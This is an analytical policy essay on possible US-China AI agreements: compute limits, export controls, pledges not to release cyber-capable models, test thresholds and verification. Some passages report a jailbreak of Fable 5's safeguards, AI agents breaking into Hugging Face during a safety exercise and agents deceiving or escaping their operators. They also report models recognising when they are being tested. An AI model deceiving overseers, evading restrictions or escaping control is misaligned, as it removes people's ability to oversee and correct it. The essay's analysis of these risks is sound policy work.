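The agreement could limit how many AI chips a country may connect or how much electricity its AI data centres may use, instead of counting operations. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of new data centres. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on large additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay.

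Large data centres are difficult to hide, but a training run inside one is not visible from outside. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 145,000 in the example would draw roughly 200 megawatts.

The pledge would have to limit a country's total computing capacity as well as the size of each cluster, because a developer can train on half the chips for twice as long or link clusters in different cities. Chips rented abroad would have to count towards the total. Better training methods would weaken the limit over time, because they produce more capable models with the same chips. A limit set in gigawatts would weaken even faster, because newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity.

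A limit that let each country add the same amount of computing power would favor China. Suppose the United States has 16 units and China has one. If each adds four, the totals become 20 and five, and the American advantage falls from 16:1 to 4:1. On IFP's figures, the lead from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to six and a half. China would still need to obtain the chips, but the United States would have agreed to let it do so.

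A limit on capacity would harm civilian uses of AI more than the other three would. Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, so a cap low enough to prevent frontier training might leave China with too few chips for its companies, hospitals and factories.

#### A cap relative to the rival's largest run

The follower could instead promise to keep its largest training run below a set fraction of the leader's. If the largest American run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the fraction were a quarter, China could use up to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about six times its largest known run, so the promise would leave room for growth. By IFP's figures, a fourfold gap in training compute would preserve a lead of about six and a half months, not counting any gain from distillation.

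This version is closest to the purpose of the pledge. The Chinese limit adjusts automatically when both countries' methods improve, and it falls if the Americans train smaller models.

The pledge requires knowing how much compute was used to train frontier models, and closed laboratories do not publish that figure. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some well-known models, and possibly nobody outside a company knows the size of a model it has not yet released. The US government would have to collect the figures and give at least the largest one to China. The US would also have a reason to understate that figure, since a lower one would tighten China's limit.

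The relative cap is also the hardest for China to accept in public, because it makes China's second place a term of the agreement. The other three can apply the same number to both countries.

#### A cap on measured capability

The drafters could limit what a model can do, for example how much AI research it can complete without human help. Better training methods would not weaken this limit, and a developer with harmless models could use as many chips as it liked. Amodei's proposed legislation would make the limit conditional, barring the training or use of models above certain thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

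The difficulty is measuring the frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can do it. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since suggested using the perplexity of its base models. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further as an assistant or agent. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

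Perplexity is a single number that is hard to fake when measured on text the model has not seen. The two governments would need to keep that text secret and agree on how to divide it into words, because both affect the result. Perplexity does not measure abilities that a model gains in later training, including much of the skill in programming and hacking that worries governments most.

Any test of a finished model also comes late, because the developer already has the weights and can run them in secret. A cap on capability would work better if the developer had to test the model at regular intervals during training and stop if it reached the cap.

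Of the four, a limit on total computing capacity seems the most practical for a pledge lasting a few years. It restricts something physical and hard to hide, and it does not depend on figures that only the developers have. The governments would still have to tighten it regularly as training methods and chips improved.

### What export controls already do

The United States has tried to limit China's compute without China's consent since October 2022, when it introduced controls that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls sweeping and unilateral. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

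The controls most limit what China can manufacture. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

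The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that also finds China far behind. It puts Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has reason to stress this gap, and so does 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing AI down.

China has much more computing power than its own factories supply, because it gets American chips in several ways. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

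- **Purchases.** In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards instead, which fall just below the limits.
- **Smuggling.** One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them under a made-up brand name.
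- **Renting abroad.** This is the largest channel. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and many other Chinese customers rent in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that they could train a model on about 300 rented servers.

If China lost all its American chips, its computing power would fall to about a third of its current level, and an American advantage of 16 to one would become 48 to one. On IFP's figures, that would add about five months to the American lead. Washington cannot take back the chips already in China, so the change would come gradually as they wore out or became obsolete.

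The November 2026 rule targets renting. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, exporters have needed licences since 19 November to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American-headquartered companies are exempt, which could leave room for deals like Tencent's with Oracle, and Norway is not on the list. But strict licensing can work. Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict its supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent.

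### What a pledge would add

In the short term, a pledge would add little to well-enforced export controls. With perhaps a sixteenth of American developers' computing power, China would mostly be promising not to do something it cannot do yet.

A pledge would become more valuable as Chinese chipmakers improved, because it could limit how many chips Huawei makes even after Huawei has the machines and memory, which export controls cannot do. It could also oblige Beijing to act against smugglers and to register Chinese companies' rentals of computing power abroad, which it may know more about than the American authorities do. Beijing's response to the H200 shows that it is willing to turn down American chips, but it did so to help Chinese chipmakers, and a pledge would hold those companies back.

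American policy is also unsteady. Trump has said that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, and Bessent has complained publicly about delays in the Commerce Department's restrictions. A pledge would still limit Chinese computing power if a later administration relaxed the controls. But if Washington lifted its controls in exchange for the pledge and China then broke it, the deal would have increased Chinese computing power, since the new chips would stay in China.

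The pledge might also reduce the risk of retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and in October 2025 Beijing answered an earlier American restriction with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. China would have less reason to retaliate against a limit it had accepted. Chinese leaders would probably ask for something substantial in return. How far Washington could rely on the pledge would depend on whether inspectors could find hidden data centres.

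### What the United States would have to promise

For the limit to be mutual, the United States would at least have to slow down. If China accepted a cap while American companies continued at full speed, the agreement would enlarge the American lead. Washington could promise to cap American training runs at the size of the current largest for a fixed period, or to make companies wait a long time before using new models to build their successors. The promise would have to cover military and intelligence projects too, because China would otherwise expect the fastest work to move there.

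Such a promise might be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. By IFP's figures, American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of the lead that comes from compute. They would still lose revenue, and an order to leave expensive data centres idle would meet strong resistance.

A stricter version would apply the same limit to both countries, as MIRI proposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up the American lead, but accept that because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused, they think it might take a couple of years before someone else caught up.

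*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, would let companies in several countries reach comparable abilities. Each side would be able to destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal, so that neither would gain if the deal broke down. Rivals could hold remote kill switches, or the United States could put new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Unlike the follower's pledge, this would give China equality, but both governments would have to accept that the other could destroy some of their most valuable infrastructure.

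Nothing suggests that Washington is ready for any of these promises. In September Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". So far, the joint guardrails he announced in November do not include limits on American compute.

### Military power and loss of control

Amodei's main military argument is that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, so a better model does not automatically produce a stronger army. A lead of a few months in general test scores probably matters little on the battlefield, but a temporary lead in finding software flaws could matter a great deal if the other side could not repair its systems in time.

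The way the drafters write the limit affects the two dangers differently.

| Limit on | Military power | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| each training run | leaves armies free to run many copies of existing models | slows the arrival of stronger models until better methods make up the difference |
| computing clusters | also limits how many copies an army can run | slows training and automated AI research |
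| the follower's run relative to the leader's | preserves the American advantage | falls only if the leader slows down too |
| measured capability | could cover specific military abilities, but armies would resist the tests | targets the danger directly, if the tests detect it |

A pledge by China alone would do little to prevent a loss of control at the frontier, because the most capable models would still be American. It would lower the chance that a Chinese developer repeated American developers' mistakes a few months later. The larger benefit would depend on American companies using the time it gained them for safety research, which the pledge could not guarantee.

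A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would address that danger more directly. Amodei offers the Cold War SALT agreements as a model, but The New Indian Express notes that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI trains its successor looks like any other from outside. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AI as capable as humans. It proposes, among other options, an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

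That separation would be difficult under a compute limit, because the same chips can serve both. An exemption for military data centres would let either government move its largest training runs there. Without an exemption, each government would have to let the other limit the computers its armed forces depend on and, to some extent, inspect them.

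## A pledge not to release dangerous cyber capabilities

Limits on compute would slow the arrival of stronger models but would not affect existing ones. Some of these can already find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Under a fourth pledge, each government would promise that developers on its territory will not make such abilities available to the public. American companies, the US government and one Chinese company all held back models for this reason in 2026, so the drafters have recent cases to work from.

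### What counts as a release

A developer can release a model by running a public service and keeping the weights, by giving access only to customers it has checked, or by publishing the weights. A company that runs a public service can watch for attacks and close accounts. If it has checked its customers, it can also switch off some safeguards for them, because a bank's security team, for example, needs answers that a stranger shouldn't get. A company that publishes the weights gives up all of this control.

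The pledge would not cover a government's own hacking. Werbach lists cyberattacks among the dangerous uses of AI that also have military or intelligence value, and thinks neither country is likely to give them up. A pledge that banned them would probably fail, or both sides would sign it and ignore it.

The drafters would still have to define who counts as part of the government. The Chinese hacking groups that FireEye studied included contractors and patriotic volunteers as well as soldiers. If Beijing or Washington could give a model to such a group and call it state use, the pledge would have a large loophole. A better definition would treat access by anyone outside the developer and the government as a release, and count contractors as part of the government only while they work under its orders.

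A pledge on release would also not cover accidents inside a company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, and a ban on releasing their model would not have stopped them.

### Why both governments might sign

Criminals attack hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries, and better tools would help them. Bessent has said he wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and China's commerce ministry has expressed a similar concern. A pledge that covered only release would let both governments keep their own hacking tools while making it harder for others to get equally good ones. They would give up less than under a limit on compute or a ban on stealing weights for any purpose.

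AI can already make part of an attacker's work very cheap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from Z.ai, public information about a recent flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. An amateur could have afforded the test but would probably have done worse, because Anthropic's researchers knew which flaws to choose and how to check the result.

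Some specialists think the pledge would come too early, and others think it would come too late. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange testing methods first and consider release restrictions only after they have rebuilt some trust. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have nearly caught up. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that it is no longer possible to keep these abilities from malicious users. His objection depends on how far behind the open models are, which government institutes and companies have since measured.

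### How Anthropic limited Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly. Earlier models could find flaws, but Mythos Preview could also turn them into exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and join several exploits into a complete attack. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), these two abilities together worried Anthropic's testers most.

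Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models sound powerful, but an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than earlier models. Some of the first comparisons hid this improvement because their tests were so easy that several models scored close to the maximum.

Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and said the model had already found thousands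 of previously unknown flaws.

The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and that Amodei refused.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and it went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from considering no existing safeguards good enough, in April, to offering a public version about two months later.

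### The American order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality.

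Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

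Anthropic considered this a minor finding. It reports that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but if its comparison is right, an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from an openly available model.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that Washington was still restricting Mythos 5, but by then the limits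 on that model were Anthropic's own, though the company coordinates them with the government.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the US government on releasing future ones. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licences.

In a similar case without a formal order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

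These cases show that Washington can stop a release within hours. However, the June order would be a poor model for the pledge, which is meant to stop criminals wherever they come from. The order restricted access by nationality, so it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated access to a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports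 that the department issued the order without consulting other agencies. Washington would need a clearer law before promising Beijing that it would control releases.

### How to write a threshold

The pledge needs a test that separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. One candidate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers, and divided an attack on it into 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

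A model could count as above the threshold if it completes the attack in at least half of its runs. Testers should switch off the developer's safeguards first, as British and American evaluators do with closed models, because the threshold concerns what the model can do.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished 6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the first version was below the line and the second above it.

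A model's true success rate is the share of runs in which it would succeed if testers repeated the test forever. The 95% interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the range is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed 3 or more times in only about one in 40 such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed 3 or fewer times about as rarely.

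| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open weights) | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Only Kimi K3 is clearly on one side of the 50% line. The results also do not establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than the first, because if both had a true rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time.

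The agreement therefore has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. With ten runs, this choice matters more than the threshold itself. If the agreement banned release only for models whose success rate was demonstrably above 50%, a model would have to finish at least 9 of 10 runs to be banned, and both versions of Mythos Preview could be released. If it allowed release only for models whose success rate was demonstrably below 50%, a model could finish at most one run, and both versions would be banned.

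More runs would help. With 100, only results between 40 and 60 successes would remain unclear. AISI estimates that one run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Newer models may cost several times as much, but the total would still be trivial for a government.

A 50% line may also be too high. Criminals can try again or attack another company, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A 10% line would better account for repeated attempts, but it would require more testing. A model that failed all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, and it would have to fail about 36 runs in a row to show that its rate was below 10%.

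A threshold also needs a precise scoring rule. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for partial progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target. The best closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A limit of 30% on the overall score would have applied to Kimi K3 even though it completed no attacks of this kind.

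The agreement should also specify how much computing each test run can use, since a model that fails within AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run might succeed with more. The testers would need flaws that weren't in any model's training data. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in one test, the model had relied partly on memorized code, so it may not have discovered the flaws itself.

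No single test will stay useful for long. The Decoder reports that the latest models are already too capable for AISI's simulations to measure. Those simulations were also easier than real networks, because the model starts with access to the network, no security staff fight back and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The drafters could include only a principle in the agreement, that a model is dangerous if it can carry out a complete attack on a realistic network without expert help, and name a joint technical group to replace the tests regularly.

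### Whether open models have reached the level of Mythos

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, all of them Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the short-task results more because it has many short tasks and only a few simulated networks.

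If the gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against relying on this estimate because it could not show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai warned on 14 August that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

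The table gives the main results for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures, which had not been independently confirmed when Z.ai released them. Irregular's results come from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
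| exploiting flaws, with partial credit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test | Irregular |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are practically level on complete exploits, since a gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Anthropic had some reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is, because it competes with Z.ai and worries publicly about open weights. But the US standards institute NIST also put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, or around the level of those available in April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

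GLM-5.3 does worse on long attacks. It completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, even though Irregular counted a scenario as completed if the model finished it once. The scenarios differ from AISI's network, so we can't infer from them how many of AISI's ten runs GLM-5.3 would finish.

AISI's forecast was therefore right about writing exploits but remains unproven for complete attacks on a network. The same is true of Uren's argument. Restricting Mythos Preview alone would now protect much less than it did in April, but newer closed models are again ahead of open ones. By AISI's estimate, open models would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. A pledge that took effect in 2027 would have to set its threshold above Mythos Preview's capabilities, because GLM-5.3 is already released and nobody can recall it.

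### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but he gave no examples. He also said that an American lead was the best defence.

CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used a DeepSeek model supports the first part of his claim, but it does not show that the model was exceptionally dangerous. In AISI's network test, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model released seven months earlier. V4-Pro rarely refused, and a run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Hackers may choose such models because they are cheap and private.

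American models have caused serious incidents too, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies documenting deception or attempts to evade restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of those agents had escaped its operators, as American ones had.

The second part of the claim is only partly right. If American companies have the best model, they can find flaws before attackers with weaker tools do. But that lead protects people only once someone repairs the flaws, and it doesn't stop criminals from using models that are already public. Bessent's evidence supports a pledge that covers open weights more than it supports relying on the lead alone.

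### Three ways to write the pledge

#### No release above the threshold

The strictest version would allow only the government and the company that built a model above the threshold to have access to it. This rule would be simple to state and would give criminals the least access to dangerous cyber capabilities.

The ban would also not help defenders, because software flaws would stay in place until a less advanced developer built a model that could find them. On AISI's figures, that might take only a few months. Companies would lose sales too. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes directly from its general skill at understanding and changing software, so companies could not sell their best programming models unless they found a way to remove the hacking ability without making the models worse at programming.

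#### Release with safeguards

The second version would let companies offer a strong model to the public if safeguards blocked its dangerous functions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer. If either looks like an attack, the classifiers block it and a weaker model answers instead.

Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that anyone who gets past them is more likely to get help with ordinary security work than with a real weapon. After the June order, it trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming more often. Anthropic thinks perfect protection is probably impossible, although by the end of June nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities.

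A pledge that treated every successful trick as a violation would therefore put both countries in breach almost immediately. The drafters could adapt a scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a trick by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others can learn it. A company would have to withdraw its model only if the rating was high and the company could not repair the safeguards within a few days. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first two criteria.

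This version suits only closed models, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, and Anthropic weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its other abilities.

#### Early access for defenders

The third version would require a company to give defenders a strong model before anyone else gets it. Anthropic did this for about nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. Two weeks may be enough to repair a few serious flaws in a browser, but it is probably too short for hospitals and factories, which often install updates late.

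Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. Large software organisations are the obvious choice, since one fix at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects millions of users. But each additional organisation brings in more staff whose accounts a criminal could steal or buy. One solution is that each government could keep a list of approved organisations, as Washington does for Mythos 5, and answer for their conduct.

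The best pledge would combine the last two versions. Defenders would get a model above the threshold first, and the public would then get it as a service with safeguards. The developer would publish the weights only if a stripped and retrained copy tested below the threshold. American companies already follow the first two steps, so Chinese developers would have to change the most. Beijing would have more reason to accept if Chinese defenders also gained something.

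### Whether defenders in the other country must be included

If American organisations alone can use a new model to repair their systems, Chinese systems stay vulnerable to anyone with similar abilities, including the US government. A Chinese official could reasonably see the waiting period as an American head start in hacking. The same would be true in reverse if a Chinese company built the strongest model.

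Giving Chinese organisations access to Mythos 5 would solve this, but Washington will almost certainly refuse. A model that finds flaws for a Chinese bank can also find them for Chinese intelligence, the danger Lutnick cited in June. Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive", and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it out of the talks.

The two countries could share fixes for software flaws instead. People in China also use Linux, Chrome and Apple's phones, so some of Project Glasswing's fixes already protect them through ordinary updates. The pledge could require a developer that uses a new model to find a serious flaw in widely used software to tell the software's maintainers, in either country, before releasing the model.

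An update can show attackers what was wrong with the old version, and GLM-5.3-Flash needed only eight hours to build an attack from flaws that were already public. The maintainer should therefore have the repair ready, and users should have some time to install it, before anyone publishes the details.

Shared repairs would not cover software that only Chinese organisations use. Beijing is unlikely to let an American company search the programs that run its power grid, and Washington would not let Z.ai search the American equivalents. Chinese defenders would have to use Chinese models for that work. If Z.ai's figures are right, GLM-5.3 already finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5, so they may need American help less than they did in April.

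## Checking that each pledge is kept

Either government could discover a breach of the publication pledge within hours, but it might never learn that someone had stolen its companies' model weights. The table compares the four pledges. Its times are rough estimates, since nobody has yet tried to check an agreement of this kind.

| Pledge | What a breach looks like | Who would probably see it first | How soon | How sure they could be |
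|---|---|---|---|---|
| not to steal weights | a copy of the model on computers outside the developer's control | the developer's security staff or an intelligence agency | days, years or never | often sure that data left, much less sure who took it |
| not to publish the most capable models | weights that anyone can download | any user | hours | certain of the release; tests would show whether the model is above the threshold |
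| not to build the compute to match the frontier | a data centre or training run above the limit | satellite analysts or an intelligence agency | months for a large new site, perhaps never for a small one | fairly sure about large sites, unsure what the chips in them are doing |
| not to release dangerous cyber capabilities | a model on offer that can carry out a complete attack | government testers or security companies | days or weeks after release | fairly sure for open weights, less so for a closed service |

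### Testing models after release

A developer cannot publish weights in secret, so the publication pledge needs no inspectors. Each government can download the other country's open models and run the agreed tests, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. These tests can show whether the developer broke the pledge, but they come too late to prevent copying.

A closed service is harder to check. Foreign testers can open an account, but they can test the model only with its safeguards on. They can show that the safeguards fail, but they need help from the developer or its government to measure what the model would do without safeguards or to confirm that defenders got access first.

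*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one side could test the other's model. The developer must supply the same model that it offers to customers, and neither side should learn the other's secrets. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could meet both conditions. The model and the test questions go in, and only the scores come out. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether the public service runs the same model. Some Nvidia chips have an early form of trusted execution environment, but it may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

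The tests are also imperfect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A test can therefore prove that a model is dangerous, but a good result is only evidence that it is safe.

### Establishing who took the weights

A thief copies a model's weights and leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. An accuser would have to establish that the weights were taken, who took them and whether a government was responsible. Network records may show that the weights were taken, but identifying the thief and any government involvement is mostly work for intelligence agencies.

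*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists intelligence work among six ways of checking an agreement. Agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and access to foreign networks without the other country's permission. But outsiders find it hard to confirm what an agency reports. If an informant in a Chinese laboratory told an American agency about a stolen model, the agency could hardly publish the evidence.

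A copy of the suspect model would be better evidence, because investigators could compare its weights with the original's. Separate training runs do not produce matching weights, and even a retrained copy would probably remain similar to the original. But if the thief kept the model in its own data centres, investigators would have no copy to examine.

Checks on compute could help in some of these cases. Baker and colleagues want developers to be able to prove that a declared model came from the training run they say produced it. A company that had stolen a model would have no such training run of its own to show. If both governments required this proof for every frontier model in a declared data centre, a company could not easily build a business on stolen weights, but an intelligence agency could still run a copy on a few dozen undeclared chips.

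The same training records could help check compliance with a rule against distillation, because they would include the training data. Scher reports that researchers have proposed methods for proving which data a model was trained on, but that these need more work.

### Three tasks in checking a limit on compute

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking limits on AI hardware. They divide the work into three tasks: making sure known chips do nothing forbidden, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable even under a low limit. The search for undeclared chips would fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

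The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, and does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Each country would need a different way to check the other. China would break its pledge mainly by adding computing power, which the United States could look for from outside. American companies already have the chips, so if they promised to keep their training runs small, China would have to find out what was happening inside data centres whose locations it already knew.

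| Method | Readiness | Cost in secrecy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite images and electricity records | satellites are in use; electricity records need the other country's help | none for satellites; records show where industry uses power | small sites, and what the chips compute |
| counting and tracking chips | partial counts exist; tracking every chip needs new rules | chipmakers' sales and customers | chips sold before tracking began, and what they compute |
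| declarations with inspections | could begin at once | foreign inspectors enter data centres | undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute |
| devices on chips, network links or power lines | mostly years away | small if the devices work as intended, large if they leak | undeclared sites |
| re-running part of the declared work | needs a data centre that both sides trust | weights, code and data enter that data centre | undeclared sites |

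### Finding data centres from outside

Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

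At a tenth of that size, a site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

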